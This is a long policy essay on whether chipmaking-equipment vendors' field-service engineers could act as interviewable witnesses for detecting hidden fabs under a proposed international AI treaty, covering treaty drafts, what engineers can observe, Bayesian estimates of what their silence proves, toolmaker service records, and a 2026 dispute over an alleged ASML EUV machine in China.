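# Chip equipment vendors' field-service engineers as interviewable witnesses under an AI treaty

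## Who are the toolmakers' engineers, and why would a treaty verifier want to talk to them?

Field-service engineers install, maintain, repair and upgrade chip-manufacturing machines in customers' factories. The machines' makers send them, some as employees and some as contractors. Few outsiders ever enter these factories, and the engineers know which machines are where. They could therefore be witnesses under an international treaty that limited advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and also limited or monitored the making of AI chips. No such treaty exists yet. Its verifier, either an international body or the other treaty party, would want to know if a state was running a chip factory it had not declared, and the engineers might be able to say.

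No government has signed such a treaty, but drafts exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has articles on chip production, inspections and whistleblowers. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and that their thresholds are guesses. Any claim about how engineers would fare under such a treaty is therefore an inference from these drafts, export controls on chip tools and older arms-control cases.

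### Fabs and the machines inside them

A fab is a factory that builds chips layer by layer on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. One machine lays down a film of material, another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern onto the resist with light, an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and measuring tools check for faults. An advanced chip goes through this loop dozens of times, over a couple of months or more, in rooms with filtered air.

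Five toolmakers supply most of the critical machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, are strongest in depositing and etching films. KLA, also American, makes inspection and measuring tools. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells the machines that apply and develop the resist, along with deposition and etching equipment. The If Anyone Builds It draft defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" broadly enough to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging, so its rules would cover the products of all five companies.

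Lithography gets the most attention because so few firms can build the machines. The newer method uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines (If Anyone Builds It, notes on chip production). The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV), uses longer wavelengths, typically 193 or 248 nanometres, and ordinary lenses. ASML leads here too, but Nikon and Canon also sell DUV machines, and many older ones are in use around the world.

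A verifier who looked for hidden fabs by tracking only EUV machines would miss a good part of what the draft treaty covers. Its category of "advanced computer chips" begins at the 28-nanometre node (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology), which fabs can produce with DUV alone. Fabs can also push DUV well past its natural resolution by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and spoils more chips.

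### One machine, from crate to scrap

Contracts vary, and so does the share of the work that a fab's own technicians do, but the life of a lithography machine usually goes roughly as follows.

Before delivery, the toolmaker's engineers check that the fab's floor, power, cooling water and gas lines will suit the machine. The machine arrives in crates, and an installation team from the toolmaker spends weeks or months assembling it, connecting it and aligning its optics. The toolmaker's engineers then run wafers through it as an acceptance test, while the customer's process engineers compare the results with the figures in the purchase contract. The customer signs when they match. Until then, the toolmaker's staff probably know the machine better than anyone at the fab.

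Fewer of these engineers are on site once production starts. Field-service engineers, who at a large fab often work as a resident team, carry out scheduled maintenance alongside the fab's technicians, who may take over the simpler jobs. When a machine breaks down, the field-service engineers respond first. If they can't fix it, a specialist from a regional office or headquarters helps in person or remotely. Another team visits to carry out upgrades, which can be substantial. For example, heise online's *Lithography systems* mentions upgrades that raise the exposure speed of machines already in place.

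The toolmaker's engineers are least certain to be present late in a machine's life, when it is moved, resold or retired. An owner who wants a machine to perform as well at a new site has good reason to ask the toolmaker to take it apart, reinstall it and test it again. But independent firms also move machines, and brokers trade in second-hand ones, especially older DUV models. When a machine is retired, the toolmaker may take it back for parts, or the owner may scrap it or sell it without anyone from the toolmaker present. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a 90% reuse rate for parts returned from field and factory.

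Service and upgrades for ASML's installed base, the machines already at customers' sites, brought in €8.2 billion in 2025. That was a quarter of the company's sales and 26.2% more than the year before. ASML attributes the increase mainly to growth in the installed base, heavier use of the machines by some customers and more upgrades to EUV machines in the field. The company sold 535 systems in 2025, including, according to its results for the year, 300 new and 27 used lithography machines, compared with 380 new and 38 used in 2024. It had more than 44,000 full-time-equivalent staff across all functions in 2025.

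ASML has delivered about 745 lithography machines in two years, and on normal practice nearly all the new ones will have had a team of its people on site. A verifier could check a list that short machine by machine, which would be much harder for etching and deposition machines because a fab uses far more of them. The sales figures and total headcount don't show how many of ASML's 44,000 employees actually go into fabs, or how many of those are local hires. The share of local hires may be the most important number for a verifier, because a locally hired engineer stays, with family and career, under the law of the state where the fab is, while a Dutch engineer on a three-week visit goes home afterwards.

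### Why an AI treaty would reach into fabs

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike algorithms or data. Proposals for AI treaties therefore tend to begin with an inventory of chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, warns that secret chip production could make any accounting based on known chips misleading. The report sees a partial remedy in the limits on money and skilled people, since a state that puts more of both into known production has less left for a hidden line. That would let a verifier estimate roughly how many chips the inventory might be missing, but not find the fab making them.

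Under Article VI of the If Anyone Builds It draft, an international agency would monitor the production of AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory from fabrication onwards, and would follow every new AI chip until its installation in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. Chip sales between treaty parties would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. The reason given is that AI chips last only a few years while a fab can keep producing them for many, and that a state might join, build up a supply chain and then leave. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds a possible cap on the total number of AI chips made each year. Such a cap would give a state that wants more chips a motive to hide a fab.

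An undeclared fab could be a whole factory that the state has kept off its list, or a production line inside a declared factory, hidden behind a wall or run under a false description. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names concealed manufacturing capability as the obvious way to defeat fab inspections, and a hidden line would be one example.

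The proposals suggest that covert production of the most advanced chips is fairly unlikely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and think that tracking critical parts of the supply chain, such as EUV machines, would probably prevent covert production for years. They add that this depends on how wide the monitoring is and on whether other ways of making chips become practical, perhaps with help from highly capable AI. According to the November 2025 draft treaty, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, though China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

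Satellites can spot the construction of a large new fab, but they are much less useful for detecting a production line inside a building already known to be a fab. That strengthens the case for asking somebody who has been inside. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspector who found EUV machines would have a good idea of what kinds of chip the site could make, and that the number of lithography machines limits its output. An inspector needs the host state's permission to count the machines, whereas a toolmaker's engineer is there because the fab's owner invited them and is paying for the visit.

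Field-service engineers may also be early witnesses. According to heise online, it takes more than a year from the delivery of a lithography machine until chips from a new production line reach shops. Packaging and distribution take up part of that time, so the warning before the first finished chips would be shorter, but the engineers who install a hidden line would still see it before it produced anything.

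### What the proposals say about human sources

None of these proposals names toolmakers' staff in its provisions on interviews, whistleblowers or the monitoring of fabs. Several come close.

Scher and Thiergart describe fab inspections that include interviews with employees, alongside human inspectors and cameras. Separately, they list human intelligence (spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities) as a way to gain confidence that no one is secretly producing chips. They also suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. They rate all three measures as highly feasible within a year. Those ratings assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of them.

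The 2025 draft agreement comes closest to proposing interviews with these engineers. Its notes on locating existing chips propose that domestic authorities interview technicians who know how to build data centres. The same reasoning easily extends to the people who install machines in fabs, but the draft's article on chip production does not apply it to them. The original If Anyone Builds It text doesn't either. It includes a right to interview only in its article on research, and that right covers people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring areas. Advances in chip fabrication count as restricted research, so the right could cover a process scientist at a fab, but probably not the person who changes the parts on an etching machine.

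The draft does offer engineers protection. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X* shields whistleblowers, including contractors and suppliers, who report treaty violations in good faith. It voids any non-disclosure clause that would stop them, forbids retaliation, and promises asylum and safe travel to them and their families. Its examples of reportable violations include concealed chips and undeclared data centres but not undeclared fabs, though the general wording would cover those. A report would not need to prove a violation, because credible information is enough for the agency's executive council to approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. The host state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Since such inspections are limited to 20 a year in any one country, a tip that gives an address would be very useful.

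All of this depends on the engineer coming forward, and he or she may prefer to keep quiet. Wasil and colleagues, who count employees, contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers, suggest paying for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their evidence. They also expect a determined state to cut its people off from the verifier, physically or digitally, so they propose adding regular face-to-face interviews.

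Harack and colleagues accept that an agreement could give the verifier a right to interview anyone in a designated group, but they think this works well enough only when little is at stake. When the stakes are high, they argue, the inspected state can keep everyone who has seen a violation out of the interview room, give sensitive jobs only to loyal people, or privately threaten witnesses and their families, even if interviewees are obliged to tell the truth. They also doubt that states would agree to searching interviews, because a person answering questions about compliance may accidentally reveal other secrets. Even if designated staff regularly travel to a neutral site where they can speak safely, the interviews fail if the state has hidden the violation from them or frightened them beforehand. Their working assumption is that whistleblowing helps in open settings such as academic research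 but not in secret government projects.

This is a strong objection, and it applies directly to a project like a hidden fab. But it depends on a state's power over its own personnel. A visiting engineer from a foreign toolmaker works for a company abroad and lives abroad most of the year. The host state did not choose that engineer for loyalty and has less to threaten them with. If that is right, part of the objection applies to a fab's own workers but not to toolmakers' engineers. This depends on how many of the engineers really are outsiders, and most of the objection returns for local hires. The worry about other secrets remains in both cases, since an engineer who has seen a hidden line has usually also seen a lot of the owner's legitimate technology.

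### Reporting and being interviewed

Article X permits engineers to speak, but a treaty that relied on them would need a stronger provision. This could be a duty to report, which would require the engineer or the company to come forward whenever a defined event occurs, or a right to interview, which would require the company to make the engineer available when the verifier asks.

A duty to report needs a trigger that an engineer can apply on the spot. Engineers told to report violations would have to interpret the treaty. If they were told to report every machine installed, moved or repaired at an address missing from the declared list, they would only need to check the address, and the company could compile much of this information from its service records without asking them. Such a duty would be less effective at exposing a hidden production line inside a declared fab, because the fab's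 address would be on the list.

The right to interview looks more useful there. An engineer may see nothing odd in a locked door, or in an order for enough spare parts to service one more machine than the fab is supposed to have, but a verifier with other evidence may find it very odd. The verifier has to know whom to call, though, and the fab's owner can infer from each summons where the verifier's suspicions lie. Routine interviews, like those Wasil and colleagues suggest for whistleblowers, would ease both problems, because if all the engineers are interviewed every year, the verifier doesn't have to single anyone out and an interview doesn't reveal a suspicion. Company reports could supply the names.

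The two instruments also apply to different parties. A duty to report can be placed on the toolmaker, which has its headquarters, bank accounts and export licences in its home state and has much to lose there. An interview requires a person the verifier can reach. If the engineer who did the work is a local hire who never leaves the host state, the company might file every report the treaty requires and the verifier might still never meet the engineer.

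## What could an engineer's testimony establish about a hidden fab?

An engineer's testimony about a hidden fab depends on what the work lets them see. An engineer who has spent a week repairing a lithography machine can usually say which machine it was, where it stood and what state it was in, but may have little idea what chips it prints or who buys them. How much each observation proves mostly has to be inferred from how toolmakers install and service their machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, gives some help by publishing a list of warning signs for exporters, several of which a service engineer would be well placed to notice.

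### What an engineer can see

The best evidence an engineer can give is a machine's serial number and where it stood. Engineers need the number to get the right parts and software, and the toolmaker knows where it delivered each machine. If an engineer says that a certain machine stood in a certain bay on 3 March, a verifier can compare that with the host state's declaration without knowing anything about chipmaking. But the statement goes out of date. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, and that an owner can easily put a machine to a different use after installation.

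An engineer who returns for scheduled maintenance and finds a machine gone can give nearly as good evidence, though the engineer won't know where it went. Other signs of a missing machine are less conclusive. The warning signs in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* include a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance, and an order to ship chipmaking equipment to a distributor with no factory when the supplier would ordinarily install it. For military and space equipment, BIS also warns about orders for enough parts to service a hundred items in a country that has two. Surplus orders for chipmaking parts are weaker evidence, since a nervous owner may be stockpiling spares.

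Engineers also walk past other companies' machines on the way to their own, and many would recognise them. How much a sighting proves depends on the machine. A December 2024 rule (BIS 2024) separates equipment designed specifically for advanced chips from equipment also used in older production. The specialised group includes machines for deposition or removal steps that improve EUV patterning, so one of them would be hard to explain in a fab that declares only old processes. The general-purpose group includes certain measuring machines that help a DUV machine align its successive exposures. BIS controls them because multiple exposure depends on good alignment, but it accepts that ordinary fabs have legitimate uses for them, so a sighting of one would give a verifier reason to ask questions but would prove little.

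Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often set up a domestic machine right beside its foreign equivalent and run the same experiments on both. A foreign engineer who services the imported machine might therefore also have some idea how far the domestic replacement has come.

An engineer who opens a machine sees how the owner has configured it and whether anyone has altered it since the last visit. BIS treats a request to service a machine as a warning sign if a third party has modified the machine for more advanced work. But an upgrade shows only what the machine can now do. The owner of an upgraded lithography machine may be using it to make advanced AI chips, or to make ordinary chips faster.

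An engineer can roughly judge how hard a fab runs a machine from worn parts and queues of waiting wafers, though the machine's own data would give a better estimate. Heavy wear is strong evidence of undeclared use if the owner has declared the machine idle. Otherwise it proves little, because most fabs try to keep expensive machines busy.

An engineer from one toolmaker normally can't see the customer's recipes, which are the settings for each production step. Recipes are among a fab's most valuable secrets, and its staff have good reason to hide them from a visitor whose employer also serves their competitors. Engineers normally don't see the chip design either, because it is on masks that belong to the customer or the customer's client, and they can test a lithography machine with a mask of their own. Wafers travel in closed boxes, and the final buyer is named in contracts that engineers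 don't need for repairs. An engineer who knows one bay very well may also never have entered the next one.

A verifier can fill some of these gaps by talking to engineers from several toolmakers. An ASML engineer can count lithography machines, a Lam engineer can count etching machines, and a KLA engineer may have worked in bays that neither of them visited. If the etching machines could handle twice as many wafers as the declared lithography machines can print, the operator has either bought too many etchers or left some lithography machines out of its declaration.

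### A declared fab that understates its capacity

A state can understate a fab's capacity by declaring all the machines but under-reporting what they produce, or by leaving some machines off the list. To detect under-reported production, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the fab. To find undeclared machines, it suggests inspections and comparisons of the building with its declared design, which could reveal a secret room. It would support both efforts with tips from human sources and a broad authority to interview people.

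Toolmakers' engineers are particularly useful for finding undeclared machines. If the state has declared ten lithography machines and the engineers who maintain them have worked on eleven, the verifier can raise the discrepancy with the host state or check it on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats international interviews mainly as spot checks on what states report about themselves, and a count of machines suits a spot check because the answer is a number. Engineers are less useful when the list of machines is complete and only the output figures are false. They may know that a machine is heavily used, but they don't see how many working chips the fab produces.

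Patel and colleagues describe a case in which the buildings are easy to find but the important fact is inside. SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced logic chips, has two fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab works on advanced logic for AI chips, and the United States had put it on its trade blacklist. The other could still import machines that serve both old and new processes, because it said it ran only old ones. Patel and colleagues regard the two as effectively one fab with a continuous cleanroom.

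Satellite photos helped Patel and colleagues find other pairs of neighbouring fabs with the same difference in legal status. A photo can show two buildings and perhaps a passage between them, but not whether wafers cross. Patel and colleagues infer that wafers do cross, but give no record of it. An engineer who worked for a month under the track that carries wafer boxes could say whether boxes regularly went through the wall, though not what was in them or why they were moved.

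BIS has since made that question less important for export controls. If a bridge or tunnel connects a building to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats both as one facility unless it has issued an opinion clearing the building thought to make advanced chips. A treaty could copy that rule. The engineer would then only have to confirm that the connection exists, which is easier to remember and harder to dispute than the number of boxes.

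How much would one extra lithography machine matter? In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, give most of the figures needed for a rough answer. They are arguing for tighter export controls, and they are open about using theoretical ceilings. Most of the advanced DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML in 2024 can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would manage

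275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million passes a year,

where a pass is one exposure of one wafer. A 7-nanometre logic chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. If a single machine did all of them, its ceiling would be 2.4 million ÷ 80, or about 30,000 finished wafers a year.

The true figure is much lower. DUV machines have to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times each, which adds 12 to 36 passes per wafer and lowers the maximum to between 21,000 and 26,000 wafers. Machines also stop for maintenance, for mask changes and when a breakdown elsewhere in the fab leaves them without wafers. Assuming those stops take up 40% of the year, 12,000 to 16,000 wafers remain. Many of the chips on those wafers will not work. The American Enterprise Institute report cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which is harder than 7-nanometre production. At that yield, and assuming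 each wafer has room for 60 large AI chips, one undeclared machine would add roughly 150,000 to 190,000 working chips a year. That is about a tenth of the 1.6 million that Huawei, SMIC's main customer, is aiming for in 2026.

The same machine could add more output inside a large declared fab. The owner could use older machines with spare capacity for the coarse layers and reserve the undeclared one for the critical layers, at 24 to 48 passes per wafer. If the rest of the fab could keep up, the machine would then add at most 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year, two to four times what it could produce alone. It is therefore worth a verifier's time to find out whether a fab has ten machines or eleven, which is the kind of thing a service engineer would know.

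### A machine moved from a declared fab to a secret one

When a machine is moved, engineers are much more likely to notice that it is missing from the old site than to see it at the new one. According to the American Enterprise Institute report, advanced DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. An engineer on a resident team would notice a missing machine within days, while one who comes only for major services might take half a year. If the fab's own technicians have taken over the maintenance, the toolmaker may not find out at all.

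The owner could replace the missing machine with another and give it the old one's label. That might satisfy an inspector who only checks labels, but it probably wouldn't fool an engineer who had repaired the original, because two machines of the same model differ in their options, replaced parts and history of faults.

After a machine is moved, a toolmaker's engineer sees it at the new site only if the owner asks the toolmaker to reinstall it, and an owner who wants to keep the site secret has a reason not to ask. Testimony would then establish that a particular machine left a particular fab between two dates, but it wouldn't give the verifier an address to inspect. Nor would it prove a violation, since the owner may have sold, stored or scrapped the machine. The verifier could still ask the host state what happened to that machine, and the state would have to produce it, its remains or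 a buyer.

A verifier could combine such answers about many machines into a ledger. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, builds a similar ledger of AI chips to look for hidden data centres. It can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which roughly limits how large a hidden cluster could be. For lithography machines, the verifier would start with the toolmakers' deliveries, subtract every machine that somebody has recently seen, and ask about the rest.

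The warehouse that Patel and colleagues mention is a harder case for engineers' testimony. If a machine goes from the port to a warehouse and then to a secret site, it never goes missing from a declared fab. The only warning might be that nobody asked the toolmaker for the installation team it had expected to send. Sales staff at the toolmaker's headquarters would notice that sooner than any engineer in the field.

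### A secret fab that never called the toolmaker

Toolmakers' engineers cannot describe a fab that none of them has visited. Even if the verifier interviews every engineer, and all of them are honest and free to talk, their failure to mention such a fab is not evidence that it doesn't exist, because they would not mention it in either case.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a state could easily make chips in secret, and think that international regulations with whistleblower programmes might be enough to catch an attempt. They may well be right, but the whistleblowers would have to be the builders, the fab's own staff or people at its domestic suppliers. For undeclared fabs, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* relies instead on satellites and other national intelligence to spot the construction, checks on fab suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections of suspicious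 sites. Toolmakers could contribute sales data to those checks, but their field engineers would have little to add.

Engineers might still know something about the people and parts a hidden fab needs. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had secretly built a prototype EUV machine. According to Semafor's summary of the investigation, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* adds that the project gave recruits identity cards with false names and told them not to reveal who they were, even to colleagues, but one veteran reportedly recognised former co-workers there.

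This is only a partial example, because one prototype machine is a long way from a working fab. But it suggests that serving engineers might notice signs of a site they have never seen, such as several specialists in the same subsystem leaving within a few months and no longer answering messages, or an old machine missing parts when nobody has ordered replacements from the toolmaker. Neither would show that a secret fab exists, since engineers change jobs and owners of old machines do take parts from one to repair another.

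### What silence proves

Most of the time a verifier will hear nothing from the engineers, and it will want to know how reassured it should be. A calculation with assumed numbers helps here. Suppose that a state is hiding a production line, that 30 engineers have worked close enough to notice it, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The 5% has to cover noticing the line as well as deciding to speak. If the engineers decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one report is

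1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Suppose also that before asking anyone the verifier thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden line, and that engineers never raise false alarms. Silence is then certain if there is no hidden line and has a 21% chance if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the verifier's suspicion after a silent year should be

(0.10 × 0.21) ÷ (0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that a state with a hidden line has a 60% chance of having silenced or screened all 30 engineers together, for instance by letting only people it controls into the building. The engineers are then free to speak in only 40% of cases, so the chance of a report falls from 79% to about 31% (0.40 × 79%). After a year without a report, the verifier would still see about a 7% chance that a hidden line exists, not much lower than its initial 10%.

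Finding more witnesses helps little when they are all silent for the same reason. The table compares a host that silences all the engineers at once with one that must silence each engineer separately and succeeds 60% of the time.

| Engineers who could have noticed | Silencing by the host | Chance of at least one report | Suspicion after a silent year (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 79% | 2% |
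| 30 | 60% chance, all together | 31% | 7% |
| 30 | 60% chance, each separately | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | 60% chance, all together | 40% | 6% |
| 300 | 60% chance, each separately | over 99% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | none | 40% | 6% |

If engineers are silenced separately, a tenfold increase in witnesses makes a report almost certain. But if they are either all silenced or all free to speak, the chance of a report can't exceed 40% however many there are, because in the other 60% of cases no one can speak. Ten engineers whom the host can't reach are as useful as 300 whom it may have silenced together. A verifier with a limited budget should therefore look for engineers with different employers, nationalities and routes into the fab before looking for more engineers.

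*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a related problem with witnesses who all agree. It models police line-ups, a small share of which are biased so that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of witnesses picking the suspect can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers that probability. This is because honest witnesses make mistakes, so perfect agreement among many of them suggests that the line-up was biased.

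If engineers normally have something to report, their silence can also suggest that the host is silencing them. Suppose each of the 30 engineers has a 10% chance in any year of reporting something harmless, such as a machine that has moved to the next bay. If honest hosts never silence anyone, an honest fab would have a year with no reports only about 4% of the time, and such a year should raise the verifier's suspicion from 10% to about 60%. But honest hosts may well silence engineers too, to protect trade secrets. If they do so as often as dishonest hosts, a year with no reports leaves the suspicion at about 10%. A careful dishonest host could also avoid a silent year by having its engineers report a few harmless things.

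The numbers in these examples are guesses, and the 5% may be too high. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used three exposed scandals to estimate how often an insider gives a secret away, on purpose or by accident. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. Even at the highest rate, 30 engineers would have less than a 1% chance of producing a report in a year, and their silence would leave the verifier's suspicion at 9.9%. Grimes meant these figures as lower bounds. For the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, for example, he counted all 30,000 agency staff as insiders, though far fewer can have known about it.

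The comparison still matters for choosing between waiting for tips and holding interviews, because nobody was questioning most of the insiders in Grimes's cases. A 5% chance seems plausible to me only for engineers whom a verifier interviews regularly and can protect. For engineers who must come forward unprompted, it would be safer to assume a figure much nearer to Grimes's.

The 10% starting suspicion is no firmer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled covert AI projects, wrote in *additional research for plan a* (July 2026) that its team members had different intuitions about such projects and remained substantially uncertain.

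False alarms would make engineers' reports weaker evidence of a hidden line. If each of 30 engineers at an honest fab had a 1% chance per year of wrongly reporting one, there would be at least one false report in about one year out of four. Even if no engineers were silenced, learning that at least one had made a report should then raise the verifier's estimate of the chance of a hidden line only from 10% to about 25%. A report that includes a machine's serial number is much stronger evidence, because the verifier can ask the toolmaker where that machine is supposed to be.

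## What do remote diagnostics and service records show, and can they be trusted?

When an engineer gives a verifier a serial number, the toolmaker can look up where that machine is supposed to be. How far to trust the answer depends on whether it comes from the machine's own data or the toolmaker's service records. Chipmaking machines produce a lot of data about their operation, but the toolmaker receives it only if the fab's owner shares it. The toolmaker's staff keep the service records, which list what they delivered, repaired, licensed and moved. The owner can't edit these records, but they contain far less about a machine's daily operation.

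### From the sensor to the toolmaker

A lithography or etching machine has many sensors for temperature, pressure, gas flow, vibration and the position of moving parts. Small controllers inside the machine read these sensors, often many times a second, and use most of the readings immediately to keep the machine steady. The controllers send some of the readings to the tool computer, which runs the machine and writes log files to its own disk. Those files are usually the most detailed record of the machine's work, but the computer overwrites old ones when it needs space.

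The tool computer also reports to the fab's own network. A fab has machines from many makers, so the machines need a common format. SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, publishes the standards for it. SECS-II (SEMI E5) defines the messages, and HSMS (E37) defines how to send them over an ordinary computer network. GEM (E30) defines what a machine should be able to do with them, such as reporting events and alarms, taking recipes and commands from the fab's host computer, and storing messages to send later if the connection is down. A newer group of standards, called Interface A or EDA, adds a separate channel for large amounts of sensor data and lets the fab decide which programs may read it.

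These standards serve production and suit a verifier less well. When a machine first connects to the host computer, it sends its model name and software revision, but the basic message has no field for a serial number. Fab staff choose their own names for their machines. A machine might therefore appear in a fab's data only as the fourth one in bay 12, and an engineer would have to supply its serial number.

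Another standard, SEMI E10, divides all of a machine's time into six states: productive, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. Standby means the machine is ready but has no work, and engineering covers tests and experiments. Non-scheduled time includes holidays and idle shifts, but also installation and rebuilding, so a dismantled machine in transit can be in the same category as one switched off for a holiday.

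A typical log records when the machine was running or idle, error codes, the number of wafers processed, the names of the recipes (though not their contents), the software version, and counters for parts that wear out. On a DUV lithography machine, one of those counters records how many pulses the laser has fired.

The data leaves the fab only with the customer's permission. In a common arrangement, a gateway computer at the edge of the fab's network collects log files from the machines and sends them to the toolmaker over an encrypted connection. The customer can filter what is sent, and might release error codes and part wear but hold back wafer counts and recipe names. A specialist at the toolmaker's headquarters who wants to look at a machine directly has to ask the customer to open a remote session, which the customer can watch and end. Some customers allow no outside connection, so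 the toolmaker's visiting engineers read the logs on site and might not be able to take copies away.

### What the toolmaker records for itself

A toolmaker would keep service records even without remote data from its machines, because it needs them for invoices, warranties and spare-part planning. After a visit, the engineer files a report with the machine's serial number, the site, the date, the work done and the parts fitted, and the customer often signs it. The warehouse records where it sent each part and which used parts came back. Upgrades and optional software usually need a licence for a particular machine. When a customer pays the toolmaker to move a machine, the move will produce a quotation, a removal report, freight papers and a new acceptance test at the new site.

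A verifier would have to read these records carefully, because toolmakers organise them around customers and billing. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC once bought an EUV machine that has never left the Netherlands. That machine would appear under SMIC in a list of sales but under ASML in a list of locations. Records could also give the wrong location for a delivered machine if the address on file is the head office of a customer with several fabs.

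Service records are also sparse where the toolmaker does little of the maintenance. If a fab's own technicians do it, the toolmaker may know only that it shipped some parts, not which machine they went into.

### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

ASML had to defend its records in 2026, when the US government suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, where nobody has been allowed to sell one since 2019. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the suspicion with the company's leaders in a series of meetings. After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a paper in Washington, "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarises the paper from Bloomberg, whose reporters had seen it. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China.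 It wrote that it automatically detects any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection across the fleet, and that customers can't remove or relocate a machine without its help because moving one requires special handling.

AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us* reproduces a version of a May interview with Fouquet, ASML's chief executive. In it, he said that ASML tracks the EUV machines its customers are using, and that all the others it had shipped had been dismantled and returned to the company.

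Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June. Several senior American officials told its reporters anonymously that they thought ASML was not acting in good faith. They said they had evidence that the company had shipped EUV-related components to China, along with special equipment for transporting EUV machines. They declined to show the evidence because it was sensitive, and they did not say they had proof of an EUV machine working in China. ASML denied all of it. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri for Reuters, quotes the company's statement that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

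DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) adds that US officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without producing evidence. People in the industry were mostly unconvinced. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration. Liu's *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (2026) reports that some observers ridiculed the idea that one could have reached China unnoticed.

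The Dutch government took the claim seriously in public but did not open an investigation. In an internal note of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), a foreign ministry official described Bloomberg's article as sharing rumours. A week later the trade minister answered written questions from parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He wrote that the authorities act on possible breaches of export controls when they have reason to, and that they had no reason to at the time. He would not say whether the Americans had shared any evidence with the Netherlands. He had already told The Economist, for *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, that his government was not currently investigating. Some people briefed on the American claim told the same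 paper that it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

Nothing published since then has settled the matter. On 29 July, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the Americans had still made no supporting evidence public. Fouquet gave the same assurance in December. He told an interviewer that ASML knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a report carried by the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网).

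### Why ASML's count did not end the argument

The two figures in ASML's paper add up to 340, which is how many EUV machines The Economist says the company has ever made. On the public evidence, the count is probably right. If it were wrong, ASML would be risking its export licences for one customer, as The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China* points out. Nobody has explained how that customer would have run the machine without ASML's engineers.

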